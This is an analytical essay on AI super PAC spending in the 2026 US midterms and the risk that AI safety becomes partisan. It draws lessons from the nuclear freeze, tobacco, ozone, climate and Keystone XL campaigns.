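The label "doomer" could also become a partisan cue. White House officials and Nvidia have used it or similar language against AI safety advocates, and attacks on effective altruism give conservatives a specific group to distrust. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the safety movement's largest donors, has also given heavily to Democrats. Leicht warns that a small cluster of donors with the same style and politics is easy to campaign against. A defense official who wants strict controls on AI would be much harder to dismiss as an effective altruist.

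### The money on each side

Both AI super PAC networks have one arm for each party. Leading the Future, the industry's network, supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife together gave the same amount, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

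Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, supports Democrats through a group called Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Republican Chris Stewart. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

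*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network. The condition may not matter much, because a nonprofit with $20 million for policy work can put more of its other donations into campaigns. Public First Action also doesn't disclose its donors.

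The networks disagree less than their fight suggests. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes that both accept some safeguards, particularly for children, and differ mainly over preemption. Voters may not have learned this from the ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that never explicitly mentioned AI. Such an ad can help elect an ally, but it also ties the network's cause to Trump's movement without explaining that cause to voters.

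### The race that Alex Bores lost

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, a coauthor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sataua puts total outside spending at over $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

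*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher had been the favorite from the start. The result therefore doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety, or that Leading the Future can end a career. A critic quoted by Axios noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate.

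Public First's spending had downsides beyond the loss. Sledge, who uses a lower count, finds that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, about 42% of the $50.7 million they put into primaries. Almost none of that money could win over a Republican. Leicht thinks the spectacle also frightened other candidates away from discussing AI, and reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position.

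### What the November results show

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested in July that the biggest spending might still be ahead. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle.

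The table lists some of the closer races, with figures from Sataua and from White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-related spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from two pro-industry groups for Darline Graham (R) | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st House district | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Democrat |
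| Florida, 25th House district | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th House district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd House district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from the Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Democrat |
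| Michigan, Senate | $1 million from the Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Republican |

Democrats won seven of these eight races, whichever network supported them. Leading the Future won when it backed a Democrat, and Public First mostly lost when it backed Republicans. The candidates' party explains the results better than their position on AI does.

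Voters were turning against Republicans for many reasons. In Quinnipiac's September poll, Democrats led by 51% to 39% in the contest for the House, and 61% of voters disapproved of Trump's work. Money from outside the AI industry also failed. The billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*).

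In South Carolina, AI money may have hurt the candidate it supported. Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Senator Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 points. Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024 while winning the national vote by 1.5. If South Carolina had moved toward Democrats as much as Quinnipiac's poll suggests the country did, Graham would have won by about 4.5 points. Attacks over data centers could explain some of the nine-point gap between that margin and the result, but so could Graham's weakness as an appointed senator who had held the seat only since July.

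Reports on the election often combine AI spending with cryptocurrency spending, which made up about $170 million of the $250 million total, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). In White's early count, the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Three of the nine losses involved only crypto money, three only AI money and three both. Of the $74.7 million that went to the losing campaigns, more than $64 million was crypto spending on one Senate race in Ohio. The AI industry still did badly in the election, but it lost far less money than the headlines imply.

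The industries can also make their record look better than it is by giving small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. The crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A similar overall success rate for an AI network would be weak evidence of its power.

### How advocates could keep both parties

A bill with one sponsor from each party, such as Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, gives voters no simple party cue. But the compromises needed to agree on the text can weaken the bill, and an election may end the sponsors' partnership. Susan Collins, one of the Republicans who sponsored the amendment against the 2025 moratorium, lost her seat in November.

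Advocates can also use different messengers for each party, such as pastors and security officials for Republicans and unions for Democrats. The vaccine experiments support this approach, since people accepted corrections only from their own side. But the messages can undermine each other. The Alliance for a Better Future, whose conservative family groups had praised the FRONTIER Act, bought an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit." The Republican senator it supported still lost, and the ad presented AI regulation to conservatives as a left-wing project.

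Leicht wants to apply the same principle to funding. Many employees of AI companies will become rich when their companies go public, and some will spend heavily on politics. If all this money goes through one or two networks, opponents can attack those networks without matching their spending. A conservative candidate may also refuse help from a group with Democratic roots, and a left-wing candidate may refuse money connected to an AI company. Leicht would prefer many separate groups, each with its own policies and people whom one part of Washington trusts. These groups would sometimes oppose each other, which Leicht welcomes because nobody yet knows which safety policies are best.

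Defenders of a single network reply that Democrats will write most technology laws and can't win without unions and child-safety groups, so donors should put everything behind one strategy that suits them. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks extra money achieves little in a bitter race once both sides have plenty. Money does more earlier, when it helps politicians find a way to talk about AI safety that fits their own views. The Bores race supports his point about bitter races, though it is only one race.

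Separate groups also have drawbacks. New ones need years to earn trust in Washington, and rival groups may tell the same legislator contradictory things about a bill. Journalists could also trace a dozen groups back to employees of one or two companies and call them fronts. To avoid this, the groups would need different donors.

The last option is to accept that Democrats are the more willing party and concentrate on them. That could work in California or New York, where Democrats can pass a law alone. In Congress, it could leave advocates with a bill that Trump vetoes, or a law that doesn't last. Democrats passed the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without a Republican vote. Three years later, Republicans cut many of its clean energy tax credits in the budget package from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. A law on catastrophic risk would have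 to survive several changes of government, because the danger grows as models improve.

### Whether the Democratic victory raises the danger

Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), which probably makes polarization more likely. Democrats will choose which AI bills get a hearing, and voters will hear about those bills as Democratic proposals that a Republican president opposes. Groups critical of AI also gave Republicans reason to see them as enemies. By late October, these groups had spent $9 million attacking Republican candidates and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh).

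The risk of partisanship is greatest for data centers, which already divide the parties in Congress, and smaller for testing, which most Republican voters support. The election gave Republicans a reason to distance themselves from the AI industry, since its money did not protect them and may have hurt Graham. Trump will not be on the ballot in 2028, so a Republican running for president could take a different position on AI from his.

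An earlier sign will come when the new Congress takes up Trahan's revised bill. If Obernolte and other Republicans keep supporting it, their voters will continue to hear that AI safety is a cause for both parties. If they withdraw because the bill no longer overrides stricter state laws, AI safety advocates will have to decide how much preemption they would accept to regain their support.

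## Earlier coalitions on nuclear weapons, tobacco and the environment

Other movements have had to decide how much to concede to get a law passed. In 1997, American health groups split over whether to support protecting cigarette companies from lawsuits in exchange for federal regulation. Campaigners on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and climate change faced similar choices about what to ask for and whom to ally with. Enough time has passed for historians and political scientists to judge the results. But people mostly remember the campaigns that succeeded, so a tactic can look effective even if failed campaigns also used it. Defeats such as that of the 2010 climate bill are therefore at least as useful for AI safety advocates to study as victories.

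### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told a meeting of American peace groups to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, instead of demanding that the United States stop alone. She thought most Americans would agree to a freeze by both sides. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, notes that she also dropped a demand against military intervention abroad. Opponents had trouble calling a two-sided freeze surrender, and Cortright (2022) points out in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that people could understand it without expertise in weapons.

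Organizers of the nuclear freeze campaign planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. They put their headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group. Nearly all major religious bodies except the fundamentalist ones endorsed the freeze, and so did 25 national unions. The AFL-CIO took longer to endorse it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it declined to endorse California's freeze measure in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to ratify an existing arms treaty first.

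On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons, the largest political demonstration in US history up to then. That fall, voters approved nuclear freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them, in ballots that covered about a third of the electorate. Support for a freeze averaged 72% in 1983 polls.

President Reagan's staff looked for ways to divide the nuclear freeze coalition. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, found memos proposing to use abortion to separate religious supporters from the secular activists who ran the campaign. One suggested taking the offensive away from the Catholic bishops "with the abortion question." The memos are good evidence of what the White House intended, but not of whether it worked. One official assumed that nearly all evangelicals opposed the freeze, but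 evangelicals supported it by three to one.

Reagan countered the nuclear freeze campaign more effectively by offering his own answer to the fear of nuclear war. In March 1983, he announced a plan for a missile shield, which the physicist Edward Teller had recommended to him as a reply to the campaign. Supporters of the shield could say that they also wanted to protect people from nuclear weapons.

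Congress then weakened the demand. The organizers had wanted to build local strength for years before seeking legislation, but members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions in 1982 and the campaign had little choice but to support them. On May 4, 1983, the House passed one by 278 to 149 (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). It was not binding, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports a late amendment that would have ended any freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. Twenty days later, the House voted 239 to 186 to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Given those totals, at least 80 or so members voted for both. AI safety advocates could similarly find that politicians sign a declaration about human control and then vote against audits.

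Scholars disagree about what the freeze achieved. Wittner gives it much of the credit for the arms agreements of the late 1980s. Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won" in April 1982, shortly after the resolution reached Congress. In 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev also met Western activists and adopted some of their ideas. Peterson thinks Wittner overstates the case, because the movement had lost its strength before the 1984 election and didn't influence Reagan's second term. President George H. W. Bush and the historian John Lewis Gaddis credited the American arms buildup. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner answers that former Soviet leaders denied that the buildup intimidated them.

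The nuclear freeze movement's effect on Reagan's language is easier to establish than its effect on the arms treaties, which also required a Soviet leader who wanted them. The movement probably helped restrain military spending too. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits it with Congress's decision to hold up money for the MX missile in December 1982. Cortright, who took part in the movement, says a parallel campaign later helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50.

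Success can also weaken a movement. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that people stop protesting once governments appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed years of protest, but the superpowers then moved their tests underground and conducted more of them. A law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans could similarly calm the public while the companies train more dangerous models.

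Forsberg's demand that both sides freeze is the part of the campaign most useful to AI safety advocates. An AI pause that binds both the United States and China answers the objection that China would win the race, provided that inspectors can verify it. But supporters of an AI freeze would be asking people to give up improvements to a product they like, and use for emails and homework, to prevent a disaster they have never seen. Americans had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, and they did not use those weapons in their daily lives.

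### The treaty that no nuclear power joined

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, tried to get a ban without the countries that owned the weapons. A nuclear power can block any proposal in disarmament forums that work by consensus, so the campaign's allies started negotiations through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, cast the only vote against.

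By December 2026, 101 countries had joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). They include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and none of the allies that rely on American nuclear protection, such as Japan. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

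The treaty still has some effects. Its first review conference ended on December 4 with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence (Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments also agreed on a way to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make owning nuclear weapons shameful. IPS found little sign of this at the 2026 review of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, where participants rarely acknowledged the ban.

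The 1997 treaty against landmines is mixed evidence for the supporters' hope. The United States never joined it but used almost no antipersonnel mines for decades. In 2025, however, five European countries that felt threatened by Russia decided to leave. Shame seems to restrain governments less once they think they need a weapon.

A treaty on AI red lines without the United States and China would have the same gap, since companies there train most of the leading models. But other countries have more leverage over AI than they ever had over nuclear warheads. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. If those two governments enforced a ban by restricting exports, they could slow a developer in a country that never signed.

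### The tobacco settlement

In the mid-1990s, American states sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Leaked documents showed that the companies had long known nicotine was addictive, and the companies began to fear that lawsuits would ruin them. On June 20, 1997, they and the state attorneys general announced a deal that needed an act of Congress. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising and regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the law would bar class actions and punitive damages for past conduct, and cap the damages the companies paid each year.

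Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had represented health advocates in the talks, although most of them had never authorized him to. The movement split over whether to accept legal protection for tobacco companies. Myers's group and the American Cancer Society were willing to consider some protection in exchange for strong regulation, but the American Lung Association and the researcher Stanton Glantz, who had published many of the leaked documents, rejected it entirely.

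Senator John McCain turned the deal into a tougher bill, with payments of $516 billion and a $1.10 increase in the price of a pack. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on ads attacking the bill as a tax. In May, the Senate removed the cap on damages. In June, supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the bill died.

Michael Pertschuk, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, considers this a lost opportunity in his 2001 book *Smoke in Their Eyes*. He faults Myers for negotiating without his allies' consent, and the deal's opponents for treating any concession on lawsuits as a betrayal, even after the bill had become much stronger. Pertschuk had worked with Myers at the commission, so he was not a neutral judge. Glantz and other opponents thought that the industry was most powerful in Congress, and that a national deal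 would therefore have rescued it when it was losing in courtrooms and city councils.

| | Deal of June 1997 | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | About $246 billion, through settlements with the states |
| FDA regulation | Yes, with limits on banning nicotine | Yes, from 2009, also with limits on banning nicotine |
| Protection from lawsuits | No class actions or punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly cap | None in the 2009 law |

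In 2009, Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco without protecting the companies from lawsuits, so on that point opponents of the deal did better by refusing it. But the right to sue turned out to be worth less than they had hoped. In 2000, for example, a Florida jury awarded smokers $145 billion in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court threw out the award six years later. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the 2009 law, and its competitors complained that advertising limits would protect its lead. That fits Yandle's description of a "bootlegger", a business that supports regulation because it profits from it.

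It is harder to estimate how many people died because of the delay. The Clinton administration had expected McCain's bill to prevent about a million early deaths. Yet the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to about 20% in 2009 without FDA regulation, as cigarettes became more expensive and cities banned smoking indoors. The FDA was also slow to use its new power. It did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in 2025. An earlier law would probably have saved some lives, though fewer than its supporters expected.

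The terms of the 2009 law offer some encouragement to AI safety advocates who refused the preemption bargain of June 2026. Its timing offers less, because it came eleven years after McCain's bill died. Tobacco kills at a fairly steady rate, so a late law can still save most future smokers, whereas a late law on superintelligence might save nobody. The health groups also bargained with companies that were afraid of juries, and AI companies have not yet lost enough lawsuits to be that afraid.

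The split could easily happen again, because the AI coalition, like the tobacco movement, has nobody with the authority to decide for all its members when an offer is good enough. Partners could at least agree before negotiations begin on who may speak for them and which concessions need everyone's consent.

### The ozone treaty and the companies that changed sides

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. American producers fought regulation for years. In 1986, their trade association and DuPont, the largest producer, announced their support for international limits. A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop producing them altogether.

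The companies had good commercial reasons to change sides. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued to make the American government act, and a settlement set a deadline for new rules. DuPont therefore faced limits at home that its foreign competitors might escape unless a treaty bound them too. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell their replacements.

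DuPont had largely stopped looking for those substitutes around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. It told officials that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Advocates may therefore need to ask for limits before a harmless alternative exists, because the prospect of limits can lead companies to develop one.

The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and poorer members got ten extra years to comply. In 1990, richer members created a fund to cover poorer ones' costs, and China and India joined soon afterward. The treaty is a precedent for acting under uncertainty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasizes in *Ozone Diplomacy* that governments signed it before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole over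 Antarctica.

There are also only a few leading AI developers, and some of their chief executives asked for a slower pace in 2026. Like DuPont, these companies would find limits easier to accept if their rivals had to obey them too. But AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, while CFCs were only 2% of DuPont's. A narrower system that helps design medicines could replace some of the benefits of superintelligence, but probably not the profits that investors expect. Governments could also strengthen the ozone treaty over many years while the damage was still reversible, and they may not be able to do that with AI.

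### The climate bill and Skocpol's diagnosis

Several large environmental groups tried to form a similar alliance with industry on climate change. In 2007, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others formed the US Climate Action Partnership with companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy. They proposed a cap on emissions and permits that companies could trade. In June 2009, the House passed a bill based largely on this plan, 219 to 212, with eight Republican votes. Its sponsors had agreed to give away most of the early permits to win over utilities and other industries. In July 2010, Senate leaders dropped the effort without a floor vote.

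In a 2013 report, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partnership had bargained with executives while Republican voters and activists were turning against climate policy. By the time its leaders sought support from Republican senators, those senators feared a primary challenge more than they feared General Electric. She compared the effort with the campaign for health care reform, which became law in 2010. Health reformers also made deals with industry, but a coalition of unions and community groups, Health Care for America Now, organized in most states. Supporters of the climate bill ran television ads but had no comparable network. Skocpol thought ordinary people would have had a reason to defend a plan that paid the permit revenue to every citizen.

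Joseph Romm, a climate writer and former energy official, put more of the blame on President Obama, who made health care his priority and did little for the climate bill in the Senate. The comparison with health reform also has a weakness, because Democrats had wanted health reform for decades and passed it without Republican votes, while those from coal states had reasons to oppose a climate bill however well activists organized. A better network might have won a few more votes, but it's far from clear that the bill would have reached the 60 it needed.

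Skocpol's argument is a reason for caution about the bargain Leicht described between AI safety advocates and technology optimists. Company support can disappear quickly, as it did when BP and Caterpillar left the climate partnership in early 2010. But AI rules have an advantage over a climate bill, because testing a few frontier models would hardly affect anyone's electricity bill and advocates don't have to persuade voters to accept higher prices. They would lose that advantage if they asked for a long pause.

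### Unions and the Keystone XL pipeline

In 2006, the Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers founded the BlueGreen Alliance to bring unions and environmentalists together in support of clean energy jobs. The Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried oil from Canada toward the Gulf Coast, tested that alliance. Environmental groups wanted President Obama to reject the pipeline, but several construction unions had agreements to build it.

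The alliance took no position on the pipeline, but the Laborers' union still quit in January 2012 because other members opposed the project. Labor was divided, and two transit unions had sided with the environmentalists. The State Department later estimated that the pipeline would employ about 3,900 construction workers for a year and around 50 people once it was running. Opponents often cited the low number of permanent jobs, but this persuaded few of the unions that mattered, because pipe fitters make their living from one temporary project after another.

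Nebraska ranchers who didn't want the Keystone XL pipeline on their land joined Native American tribes and climate activists to oppose it, and their lawsuits and protests delayed the project. Obama rejected it in 2015, Trump revived it, and Biden canceled it in 2021. The State Department had concluded in 2014 that stopping one pipeline was unlikely to change how much oil Canada extracted, because producers could use other routes. Supporters valued the campaign mainly for the movement it built.

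Data centers put AI safety advocates in much the same position, between residents who want to stop a project and unions that want to build it. The BlueGreen Alliance lost the Laborers but kept the Steelworkers, which suggests that a coalition can survive such a fight if it lets each member take its own position on the disputed project. Advocates could support a union on whistleblower protection and still oppose it at a zoning hearing, though some unions would probably refuse to work with them on those terms.

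### How far the comparisons go

| Problem | Visible victims | Who had to change | Substitute | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and weapons tests | Two superpowers in the 1980s, nine states now | Conventional weapons | Eight years from Forsberg's speech to the 1987 missile treaty |
| Tobacco | Millions of smokers and their families | A few large companies | Nicotine gum and patches | Twelve years from the deal to a federal law |
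| CFCs | Few at the time | A small number of chemical companies | New chemicals, within several years | Thirteen years from the first warning to a treaty |
| Climate change | Many, though it is hard to prove what caused one flood | Most of the economy | Clean energy, which was still expensive in 2009 | Decades, with no national cap |
| AI catastrophe | None | A few leading developers, with others close behind | Narrower AI systems | Unknown, possibly a few years |

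AI looks more like CFCs than like climate change because it has few leading developers. The lack of victims makes it harder than any other problem in the table, and families harmed by chatbots only partly make up for this, because their stories are about a different danger. The number of developers could also grow, since anyone can copy an open-weight model, while no country could download a nuclear arsenal.

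Six cases can't show which tactic works, since they differed from each other in many ways at once. If the ozone treaty had failed, historians could have explained the failure just as easily by the companies' early resistance. A fairer test would compare how often each tactic succeeded across every campaign that asked for limits on a dangerous technology, including those that dissolved after one meeting. Even that sample would include only failures that left people alive to study them. Tobacco campaigners could try again after losing in 1998, and people survived every year in which the superpowers failed to agree.
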